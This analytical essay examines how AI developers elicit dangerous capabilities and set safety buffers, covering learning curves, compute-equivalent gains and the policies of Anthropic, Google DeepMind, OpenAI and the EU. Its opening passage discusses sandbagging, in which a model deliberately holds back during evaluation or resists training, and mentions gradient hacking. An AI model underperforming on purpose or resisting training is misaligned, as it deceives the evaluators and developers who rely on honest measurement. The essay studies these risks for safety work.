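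Training can also fail when the signal is right. A developer may be unable to obtain enough demonstrations. If a model holds back only very rarely, training penalises it so little that the behaviour may survive, which matters if a single success would be dangerous. Clymer also mentions gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with how training changes its weights, but he worries more about ordinary failures.

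When he wrote the essay, he thought that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, in which case a developer could simply prompt a helpful-only model. That lack of capability is harder to assume in 2026. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training, though they were less inclined to act on it. The experiment did not show that any of these models would succeed in resisting real training.

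### Reading a learning curve

Testers of a new model have no password to show how high its score could go, but they can train copies of the model on increasing amounts of data and see whether the score is still rising. The table gives invented results for three models on the test from the earlier example, which had a capability threshold of 65%.

| Training examples | Model A | Model B | Model C |
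|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 55% | 46% | 45% |
| 100 | 59% | 50% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 45% |

Model A gained 10 points from the first 10 examples, 4 more by 100 and 1 more by 1,000. If the gains keep shrinking, increasing the number to 10,000 would add less than a point. The tester can reasonably claim that this kind of training has reached saturation, meaning that more of it would make almost no difference.

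Model B also ends at 60%, but it gained 10 points from the last tenfold increase in data. A similar gain from another tenfold increase would take it to 70%, well past the threshold. A system card that gave only the final scores would make the two models look equally safe.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way that a curve like B's could arise. Suppose a task requires 20 separate pieces of knowledge and each training example teaches one at random. After 20 examples, the model will have learned about 13 of them, and it will need about 72 examples on average to learn them all. If the model can't do the task until it has every piece, its score will stay low for most of that time and then climb. A tester who stopped at 20 examples would see a flat curve and could wrongly conclude that the model had reached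 its limit.

Part of model A's early jump could also come from learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues point out that models learn this quickly, which raises their scores before they get any better at the task. Scoring only the answer, and accepting it in any format, removes most of this effect.

Model C hardly improves after fine-tuning. It may lack the skill, or the training may not work. The tester can check by running the same training on a similar model known to have the skill, as Jang and colleagues did with unlocked versions of their models. If that model improves, the training set-up is probably sound, but C could still be resisting it.

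Small differences between points on a curve may be noise. On a test of 200 questions, A's final one-point gain is two more correct answers, which the tester can't distinguish from no gain, even by using the same questions each time. Repeating the training with the examples in a different random order would show how much the scores vary by chance.

Even a flat curve supports a claim only about the method and data that produced it. Suppose model A's curve levelled off after training on demonstrations written by graduate students, and the tester then repeats the training with demonstrations from leading specialists. The new curve might level off at 66%, just above the threshold, and the tester could not have predicted this from the first curve. The locked models in the 2024 study levelled off in this way when they learned from Llama 7B.

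The case for saturation would be stronger with separate curves for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the two combined, using demonstrations from more than one source. If all the curves level off at about the same score, a better result would require something the tester hasn't tried. *U*, the allowance for under-elicitation, should cover that possibility.

### Revealing a skill or teaching one

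Fine-tuning can also teach a model a narrow trick, as happened in the auditing game. One of the tests was tic-tac-toe against a program that always made the same moves in the same position. After training on a single winning game, most models scored close to 100%, because they could win by repeating the moves from that game.

Oak's hacking result is harder to interpret because training on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13. The demonstration therefore added about 22 points beyond what the password unlocked. It may have corrected ordinary mistakes, such as misusing a tool, or taught the model something about these particular challenges.

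*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting a capability if it only makes behaviour already within the model's reach more reliable, and as creating one if it brings new behaviour within reach. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so a tester can't tell which has happened from the method or the size of the gain.

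The amount of information the model needed is a better clue. Donoway and colleagues measure it with a quantity they call excess description length, or EDL:

**EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)**

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first training example just before it trains on that example, ℓ₂ is the same for the second, and so on for all *n* examples. *L* is the average loss on new examples after training. Loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. It is 1 bit if that probability is 50% and 2 bits if it is 25%, which is the same as guessing at random on a question with four options.

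Suppose two models start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per example, and both end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The first already has the skill. Its loss stays at 2 bits for 10 examples and then drops to 0.5, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5, or 15 bits. The second has to learn the skill. Its loss falls evenly over the whole run, averaging 0.75 bits above the final level, so its EDL is about 750 bits. The second model therefore needed 50 times as much information to reach the same loss.

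*Bits That Count* reports differences of this kind in real language models, across several model families and types of task. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. But EDL also depends on the training method, and a model that already has a skill could have a high EDL if the training is inefficient. A high EDL is therefore weaker evidence that training taught the skill than a low EDL is that training elicited it.

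The distinction between existing and newly taught skills matters most for risk when an attacker can only send prompts. Such an attacker might bring out a skill the model already has but can't train it in a new one. If the developer's training taught the model most of what it needed to pass the test, the score overstates the danger from that attacker.

For an attacker who can fine-tune the model, the difference is mainly in how hard the training data is to get. If ten ordinary examples are enough, almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can get the result. If it takes thousands of examples from specialists, the test shows what an attacker could do with that data, and the developer has to judge who could obtain it.

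## Setting the safety buffer for later gains

When the learning curves in a test go flat, more of the same training would hardly raise the score, but new methods or tools still could. In the inequality *S* + *U* + *G* < *T*, *G* is the allowance for these later gains. The developer has to set *G* before anyone knows how large the gains will be.

Developers' rules on later gains mix three different measures. A safety buffer is a gap in capability. If the threshold is 65% and the developer acts at 55%, the buffer is 10 points. A test interval limits the time or training allowed before the developer tests again. A promise to retest commits the developer to reassess a released model when something changes, such as someone publishing a better way to fine-tune it.

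A buffer works even if nobody is monitoring for later gains, but large enough gains will use it up. Frequent tests help little without a buffer, because a model that scores just below the threshold today may cross it before the next test. A promise to retest helps only if the developer notices the change and can still act on the result.

The buffer also has to be larger when tests are further apart. If scores are rising by 2 points a month, a developer that tests every three months has to act at least 6 points below the threshold, and one that tests every six months has to act at least 12 points below it.

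### Measuring a buffer in compute

Test points are an uneven measure of progress, so some developers have used training compute instead. Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. If better methods make a model as capable as one trained the old way with four times the compute, its effective compute is four times its actual compute.

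Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to post-training enhancements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the multiple of training compute that would have improved performance by as much as the enhancement did:

**P(*g* × *C*) = P′(*C*)**

Here P(*C*) is the score of an ordinary model trained with compute *C*, P′(*C*) is its score with the enhancement, and *g* is the compute-equivalent gain.

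Suppose that on the test in the running example, every doubling of training compute adds 5 percentage points. A scaffold that raises a model's score from 45% to 55% adds as much as two doublings, so its compute-equivalent gain is 4x. The fine-tuned model's 60% is three doublings above the helpful-only model's 45%, a gain of 8x.

### Anthropic's rule of 2023

Anthropic worried that a model could cross a threshold between tests, because models come in discrete sizes and thorough tests take a long time. In the first version of its policy, it promised to test for the next safety level after every 4x increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a 6x buffer, meaning the tests should give a warning when the model still needs six times its effective compute to reach the threshold.

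To see how much room this left, set the warning level at 1, which puts the threshold at 6. A model just below 1 passes the test, and training continues. The next test is due when effective compute has grown by 4x, so just before it the model can be at almost 4:

**6 / 4 = 1.5**

In the worst case, 1.5x remained to cover abilities the testers had failed to bring out of the model, any new techniques, and training that continued during the tests. Anthropic gave that continued training as its reason for making the buffer larger than the interval. On the invented test, where a doubling is worth 5 points, the 6x buffer is about 13 points and the 4x interval uses 10 of them, leaving about 3.

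A finished model has a larger buffer. If Anthropic stopped training just below the warning level, the whole 6x was available for missed capability and later gains. The 1.5x applies to a model that has grown by almost 4x since its last test and has not been retested.

Neither figure includes a margin for a poor test. With a 13-point buffer, the developer in the example would have to act at about 52%. The helpful-only model scores 45%, well below that level, but reaches 60% after fine-tuning. Testers who skipped the fine-tuning would have missed an 8x gain, which is larger than the buffer.

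Anthropic built the buffer into its tests by making them easier than the dangerous activity. For self-replication, it planned a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in 10 tries, and it would trigger the warning if it passed half the tasks. If the tries are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each try has about an even chance of passing the task. These rules are cautious, but Anthropic gave no calculation connecting them to the 6x buffer.

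If a test triggered the warning, the policy said Anthropic would pause training unless it already had the security measures for the next level. If Anthropic found that the test had been too cautious, with a buffer of more than 6x, it could write a new one. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic had a separate procedure for models that customers were already using. If it found that it had under-elicited such a model, and that the model could reach the warning level, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, then investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy. Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it usually wouldn't need to withdraw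 the model. A buffer can therefore also give a developer time to fix a mistake after release.

### What could use up the remaining 1.5x

The 1% rule already counted the cheap techniques that Anthropic knew of, so the buffer had to cover only gains that testers missed or that came from techniques invented later.

Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest how large the gain from a single new technique could be. They reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating training data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a 5x increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20x increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

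Most of these techniques were public by the time Anthropic wrote its policy, so they should have been part of its tests. But if someone had invented a comparable technique the day after a test, a 5x gain would have exceeded the remaining 1.5x buffer. For a finished model just below the warning level, the same gain would have reduced the buffer from 6x to 1.2x. A 20x gain would have taken that model to more than three times the threshold.

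Those estimates are outdated because they come from models with far less training in reasoning and tool use than the models of 2026. Developers have since built many of the same techniques into training, so applying them again afterward adds little. For example, taking the most common of many answers did not raise gpt-oss's biology scores.

In a footnote on the overall pace of AI progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives a more recent, informal estimate of 3x a year for the effect of post-training enhancements. If a finished model gained at that rate, the 2023 buffer would have run down as follows.

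| Time since the test | Gain at 3x a year | Left of 1.5x | Left of 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.1x | 4.6x |
| 6 months | 1.7x | None | 3.5x |
| 12 months | 3x | None | 2x |
| 20 months | 6.2x | None | None |

At this rate, a 1.5x buffer lasts about four and a half months. That was enough for a three-month interval but not a six-month one. Over three months, it left 1.1x for mistakes in elicitation. The calculation is rough because the 3x figure describes progress across the industry, including developers' work on new models before release. An unchanged model might gain capability more slowly, or it might gain none for a year and then a great deal in a week.

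Measurements on unchanged models from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Wallace and colleagues' biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points to gpt-oss on OpenAI's own tests, and browsing added up to 8.4. If doubling compute adds 5 points, as on the invented test, then 4.6 points is equivalent to 1.9x the compute and 8.4 points to 3.2x. If doubling adds 10 points, the same gains are equivalent to 1.4x and 1.8x. Without knowing how scores on each test change with training compute, nobody can tell whether the gain from biology training would have stayed within a 1.5x margin.

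Kaunismaa and colleagues found that open models can improve by training on the outputs of safeguarded ones, which is more troubling for anyone setting a buffer. When another company releases a better safeguarded model, it may also be releasing better training material for every open model already in circulation. The developer of an open model can't predict such releases from its own research plans.

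### Why the conversion is fragile

The same enhancement can have a different compute-equivalent gain on each task. A browser, for example, helped gpt-oss with biology but hardly at all with hacking. A single multiple such as 6x doesn't reflect these differences. An average over many tasks would understate the gain on some and overstate it on others, and an attacker needs gains only on the tasks that matter for the attack.

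Sometimes no amount of compute corresponds to the gain, so the formula has no solution for *g*. For example, a small model with a browser can look up something published after training, but a larger model without a browser may never be able to answer a question that depends on it.

Gains from different techniques also may not multiply. Two techniques that each give a 3x gain would give 9x together if they fixed unrelated weaknesses, but might give little more than 3x if both mainly caught careless errors. Some techniques help more in combination, since a new tool may be useless until somebody trains the model to use it. A tester who measures each technique separately could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the total gain.

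On long tasks, a modest improvement in a model's reliability at each step can take it from occasional to regular success. If a model has to complete ten steps and has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each, it finishes the whole task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 35% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 60% of the time. Before the improvement, its overall scores may be so close to zero that the tester sees no trend to extrapolate.

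The measure of compute can also miss gains from better tools. In 2023 Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute by a model's loss on test data, which shows how well the model predicts text. A scaffold that lets the model run code and check its work doesn't change that loss. The three-month tests were meant to catch such improvements, but nobody could convert three months of better tools into a share of the 6x.

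By 2025 Anthropic had acknowledged the problem. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it counted elicitation gains in calendar time because it had no metric for them. It planned to measure effective compute during pretraining on data closer to the dangerous skills, such as coding and science, but called this an open research question.

### How Anthropic dropped its numbers

Anthropic dropped these numbers in two stages. In October 2024, it abandoned the 6x buffer and the 1% rule. It kept the 4x interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It said it dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how far a model should stay below a threshold. It lengthened the interval because, it said, testing every three months had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

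A review of the policy's first year supports both points. Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, and had relied there on observation and rough predictions. It finished its latest round of tests three days late to improve the elicitation, yet some tests still left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but they show that the 6x buffer was partly an aspiration even while it was official policy.

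If progress runs at 3x a year, waiting six months between tests instead of three allows another 1.3x of progress. The slower schedule is safer if the extra time lets testers bring out more than 1.3x of capability that they would otherwise have missed. Tests that leave out step-by-step reasoning could easily miss more than that.

The case for dropping the buffer is weaker. A developer that can't tell how far a model is from a threshold has a reason to leave more room. Anthropic could have kept 6x as a minimum and admitted it was a guess. But a precise number that nobody can measure may give false comfort, and staff might have spent their time defending the figure instead of improving the tests.

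Version 2.2 still included several written protections. It required a full assessment of a new or existing model if the model showed at least a 4x gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months of new elicitation methods had accumulated. By Anthropic's estimates, both conditions would have been met at about the same time. It estimated that training compute was growing 4.2x a year and that better algorithms contributed another 2.8x, for combined growth of 11.8x a year. At that rate, effective compute increases 4x in a little under seven months.

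To pass the assessment, the model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic promised to forecast informally how much elicitation techniques would improve before the next full assessment and how well models would then do on the same tasks. It included a safety margin for theft and for its own fine-tuning products but did not say how large. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual 4x of further training. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

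That last rule partly served as a buffer because it put the burden of proof on the company. The less certain the evidence became, the sooner Anthropic would have to add safeguards. But its chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy would decide whether a case was good enough, and outsiders had no figure against which to check their decision.

The second stage came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It has no buffer multiple, compute interval for tests, or standard for elicitation in its main text or two appendices. One appendix covers what Anthropic will do if its competitors are behind it or have strong safeguards, and the other gives Anthropic's reasons for no longer defining future safety levels by lists of controls.

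The 4x and 6x figures now appear only in the changelog, under October 2024. Anthropic describes the February rewrite there as comprehensive and refers readers to a post it published the same day. The entries for the four later versions don't mention buffers or elicitation. The idea of effective compute still appears in a footnote on automated AI research, where Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year's 9x "effective scaleup" would become 81x if progress doubled in speed.

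Anthropic has replaced its test interval with a reporting interval. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models and includes the results of capability tests. It will also publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, a phrase it used to define with a number. For models in internal use, it will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

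### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for rewriting the policy. Under the earlier version, Anthropic would have had to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic also said it could not specify far in advance which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

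Competition explains why a company would hesitate to promise a pause, but not why it would stop promising to fine-tune its models before testing them. A thorough test costs far less than a pause, and a developer that goes ahead because of its competitors still needs to know how dangerous its model is. The difficulty of choosing tests in advance is a better reason for leaving out particular tests, but version 2.2 had already left them out while keeping a general standard of elicitation.

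SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, had already called the 2024 update a step backwards because it replaced precise commitments with qualitative ones. After the 2026 rewrite, Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger builds gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A buffer is meant to set off an alarm while there is still time to act.

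The rewrite also removed the procedure for under-elicited models already in use. For example, Anthropic might find two months after release that a new fine-tuning method brings a model up to a threshold for biological weapons.

- **Under version 1.0**, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses.
- **Under version 2.2**, it would have to bring in the stronger safeguards promptly or use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one.
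- **Under version 3.4**, it would have to discuss the model in its next Risk Report, which could be months away.

Anthropic might well act just as fast today. It says in version 3.4 that it would strongly consider pausing development or deployment even where the policy does not require it, and it promises to maintain its existing protections against biological misuse. These would still apply to the model in the example if the new method affected only a known kind of weapon. If stronger protection were needed, Anthropic would decide how to respond.

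Anthropic has moved towards acting on forecasts in one area, automated AI research. Under version 3.4, its threshold for that area can be met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not itself meet the threshold.

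This works like a buffer measured in time, since Anthropic acts before a tested model has shown the capability. It also doesn't require converting time into compute. But it depends entirely on Anthropic's own forecast, and the same policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have no similar wording about expected capability.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Code

Google DeepMind's rules have changed in a similar way. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It promised an "adequate" buffer to cover the gap between tests but did not say how large the buffer would be.

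The February 2025 version dropped both intervals and introduced an alert threshold, a score at which a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. "Critical capability level" is Google DeepMind's term for a capability threshold. The company said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress became too fast for the buffer.

This ties the buffer to the interval more directly than Anthropic's early rule did. If Google DeepMind expects a score to rise by 3 points a month and plans to test again in four months, the alert threshold has to be at least 12 points below the critical level, and lower still to allow for under-elicitation. An outsider can check the reasoning only if the company publishes the expected rate, the date of the next test and the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level.

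In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI committed to running its evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, half the increase that Anthropic allowed. The 2025 framework gives no such figure and states no buffer. OpenAI tests each frontier model it plans to release, treats the result as a lower bound, and says it will watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

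Treating a score as a lower bound is sensible, but a decision-maker still needs to know what to do with a model that scores 60% when the threshold is 65%. Of two assessors who both follow the framework, one might add 3 points for uncertainty and release the model, while the other might add 10 and require more safeguards.

The EU's Code of Practice combines all three kinds of protection. Signatories' safety margin must allow for under-elicitation, later gains and safeguards that fail. They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a set time, amount of training compute or stage of development. They must update the Model Report when they have reason to think their case for safety has been seriously undermined, for instance by further training or new tools. For their most capable models on the market, they must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, with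 some exceptions.

The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, so one signatory could use 2x and another 10x. But signatories have to explain their reasoning to a regulator, which companies that follow only their own policies don't have to do.

| Rules | Buffer in capability | Test interval | New assessment of a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | 6x effective compute | Every 4x and every 3 months | If under-elicitation comes to light, with set steps to follow |
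| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Headroom of unstated size | 4x, or 6 months of new techniques | At the same points |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None stated | None stated | In a Risk Report every 3–6 months |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Alert threshold of unstated size | Periodic | More often if progress outruns the buffer |
| OpenAI (2025) | None stated, but scores count as lower bounds | Before each frontier release | After major changes in deployment, or as techniques improve |
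| EU Code (2025) | Safety margin that the developer sets | Trigger points that the developer sets | When the safety case weakens, and usually every 6 months for the most capable models |

The companies have all moved from stated multiples to judgement, and the intervals that remain in Anthropic's policy and the Code are in months. With a multiple, unlike a calendar interval, a developer has to test sooner when faster progress means it reaches 4x sooner.

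According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding is about development inside the company, and gains on finished models may not have sped up as much. If they had, they would have risen from 3x a year to 9x, and a model could gain 3x instead of 1.7x in the six months between reports. To keep the same protection, Anthropic would have to report every three months or make its safety buffer almost twice as large.

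### Retesting a hosted model and a released one

Retesting can replace much of the buffer if the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer then has to predict progress only until the next test, plus the time it takes to reach a decision and act, instead of two years ahead. If it tests every six months and needs another month to respond, a gain of 3x a year comes to 1.9x over those seven months. When a new technique pushes the model over the threshold, the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model.

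But the developer has to know about the technique, and even published methods take time to try, especially if they require long training runs. A company that waits for the next scheduled test could leave the model exposed for months, which is why version 1.0's separate response to under-elicitation mattered.

Retesting an open model can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so the buffer at release has to cover every later gain for as long as the model remains useful to an attacker. At 3x a year, gains reach 9x after two years and 27x after three. On the invented test, where each doubling adds 5 points, those gains would add about 16 and 24 points. The fine-tuned model at 60% has only 5 points of room, so its developer could not justify releasing the weights, even if it could justify hosting the model and retesting it in three months.

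Stolen weights create the same problem, except that the developer does not choose when it begins. A developer that relies on retesting therefore also relies on keeping its weights secure.

Retesting an open model is still worthwhile. A bad result can give the developer reason to withhold a stronger successor, and it can be used to warn governments and the people who defend likely targets. A developer can also postpone the decision on open release by first offering the model as a hosted service. If it does this for six months and keeps trying new techniques on the model, it will have measured some of the gains that it would otherwise have had to guess. It would still have to guess the rest, but from a better score and a known rate of improvement.

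## What developers and outside testers report

Outsiders can judge a company's tests and any buffer it keeps only from what the company publishes or lets others check. To use a score in the inequality *S* + *U* + *G* < *T*, a reader needs to know which version of the model produced it, how often that version refused, whether the testers trained it on the task, how much effort they spent, and how far the score was from the threshold.

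### The record in early 2025

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed what developers had published about their models' dangerous capabilities. They found that companies rarely reported results for both a version without safeguards (in effect, a helpful-only model) and the version the public uses.

| Developer and model | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
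|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with scores and methods | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for a "low-refusal" version, reported as above or below a threshold | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | No | A brief test on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

The table covers models from 2024, so it doesn't show what the same companies publish now. It does show why missing results can matter. Google reported results only for the version of Gemini 1.5 with its refusals in place, but its cloud service let customers fine-tune that model without restrictions on the training data. A customer could therefore have removed the refusals that the published results depended on.

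Among the developers that reported anything about chemical and biological risks, Meta gave the weakest report. According to Bowen and colleagues, it consisted of a single statement that Meta had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in the abilities of malicious actors using the largest Llama 3.1 model. Readers cannot tell from this statement whether the model refused participants' questions, what the comparison group used instead of the model, or how large an effect the study could have detected. A study with ten people in each group would usually fail to find a statistically significant difference even if the model doubled their chance of success from 30% to 60%. Because Meta published the weights, an attacker could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so testing a version that still refused would have provided little evidence of what an attacker could do.

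The labels developers use can also be misleading. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers could not tell whether that version refused 1% of the questions or 20%.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is far more detailed than any of these. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry, and that it was below High in AI self-improvement. Under-elicitation can't have made the cybersecurity rating too low, because Critical is the top level, but it could have made the biology and self-improvement ratings too low.

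The table covers OpenAI's capability assessment. "Not disclosed" means OpenAI does not mention the point there, though it may still have done the work.

| | Biology, tests for High | Biology, tests for Critical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | High, as a precaution | Below Critical | Critical | Below High |
| Helpful-only scores | Not disclosed | Yes, on most tests | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
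| Task-specific fine-tuning | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Elicitation budget | Not disclosed | Tools and data, but no cost or staff time | Running time, agents or attempts on some tests | Time and hardware limits on some tests |
| Remaining refusals | Yes, through adjusted scores | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Safety buffer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not needed | Not disclosed |

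OpenAI says it tried a variety of elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It adds that its results are a lower bound, because more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much more. For gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI fine-tuned the model and published what that added.

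The budget row would be different for safeguard testing, where OpenAI does give a figure for computing power. It estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on A100 chips, or 100 chips running for almost three months. This counts only the computing power needed to run Astra itself. OpenAI can evidently measure this kind of use, but it gives no comparable figure for its attempts to raise Astra's scores in biology.

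### Sixteen refused questions

For its High-level biology tests, OpenAI reports one score that treats refusals as ordinary answers and another that counts each refusal as a success. The third column below applies the usual correction for refusals, assuming OpenAI marked all of them wrong in the first score. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Reported score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
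|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The tacit knowledge test is the clearest example of what good reporting makes possible. It has 60 questions, so scores of 63.3% and 90% correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. The difference is the 16 questions Astra didn't answer, and it would have needed 10 of them right to reach the threshold. Guessing among the four options would have given it about 4 more correct answers, for a score of 70%. If it had done as well as on the questions it answered, it would have got about 14 right and easily passed the threshold.

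A reader can work all this out because OpenAI gives the number of questions, both scores, the threshold and the reason for the threshold (it is the experts' consensus score). These details don't show which side of the threshold Astra is really on. A helpful-only version would have answered the 16 questions. OpenAI had such a version and used it in its Critical tests, but it was already treating Astra as High, so running the easier tests again would not have changed the classification.

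When refusals count as successes, a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI says that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the large jump in some scores to safety training rather than new ability. The adjusted score is therefore a sound upper limit for one model but a poor way to compare a model with its predecessor.

OpenAI calls the adjusted scores an upper bound and the evaluations as a whole a lower bound. Both can be true, because ending the refusals alone can't raise the ProtocolQA score above 45.4%, but training Astra on similar problems might. Even with every refusal counted in its favour, Astra is 8.6 points below the threshold and only slightly ahead of the 39.2% OpenAI reported for o3 a year earlier. The set-ups may differ, so the result could reflect a real weakness that has persisted or a test that didn't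 bring out Astra's full ability. Training Astra on similar tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would have helped show which.

### The claim that Astra is below Critical in biology

OpenAI uses four harmless prediction tasks to look for precursors of the ability to help an expert create a new biological threat. Astra has to predict how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package genetic material, how mutations change the function of a human protein, which receptors let certain bat coronaviruses into cells, and which mutations will appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host.

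| Task | Astra | Helpful-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus-shell packaging | 0.528 | No separate figure in the text | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | Not given in the text | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on one, so refusals were not keeping the scores down. The released model's scores alone could not have shown this. OpenAI doesn't say how often the helpful-only version still refused, but the tasks are harmless, so there is little reason to expect refusals.

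The distance from the threshold varies a good deal between tasks. The score on the evolution task measures how low a probability the model assigned to the mutations that actually appeared. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, the helpful-only version would have had to assign those mutations about 24 times the probability to reach the threshold. The packaging result is much closer to its threshold of 0.600. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra has covered 77% of the distance from that score to the threshold.

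Packaging is also the task where better elicitation is easiest to imagine. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and a computer to analyse them with, so a good result depends partly on the method of analysis the model chooses. Training Astra on similar problems might teach it to choose better. However, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, which may mean that the examples limit what any model can predict.

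The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says it drew on internal discussion and, for three of them, a survey of 14 outside experts. It does not say how far below the danger level it meant to set them. Astra's 0.528 is comfortable if 0.600 already includes a generous buffer, but if 0.600 is the experts' best guess at where danger begins, only 0.072 is left to cover everything the testers missed and everything people invent later.

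One of the two tests that OpenAI is retiring shows why a low score needs explanation. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Exactly one was right, but OpenAI did not tell the model so. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If naming only the right protein is enough for credit, choosing one of the five at random would score about 20%. A capable model that scores zero is therefore probably failing for some reason other than a lack of biological knowledge. It may have named several proteins each time, or none. OpenAI also found that some unfinished versions of the model had learned from a label left in the test environment that there was only one right answer. OpenAI's explanation of these faults is more useful to other testers than the score.

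### A model that can hide what it can do

In AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs (78.05%) from the company's own research. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in its discussion, so readers can't tell whether Astra fell short by one bug or as many as nine.

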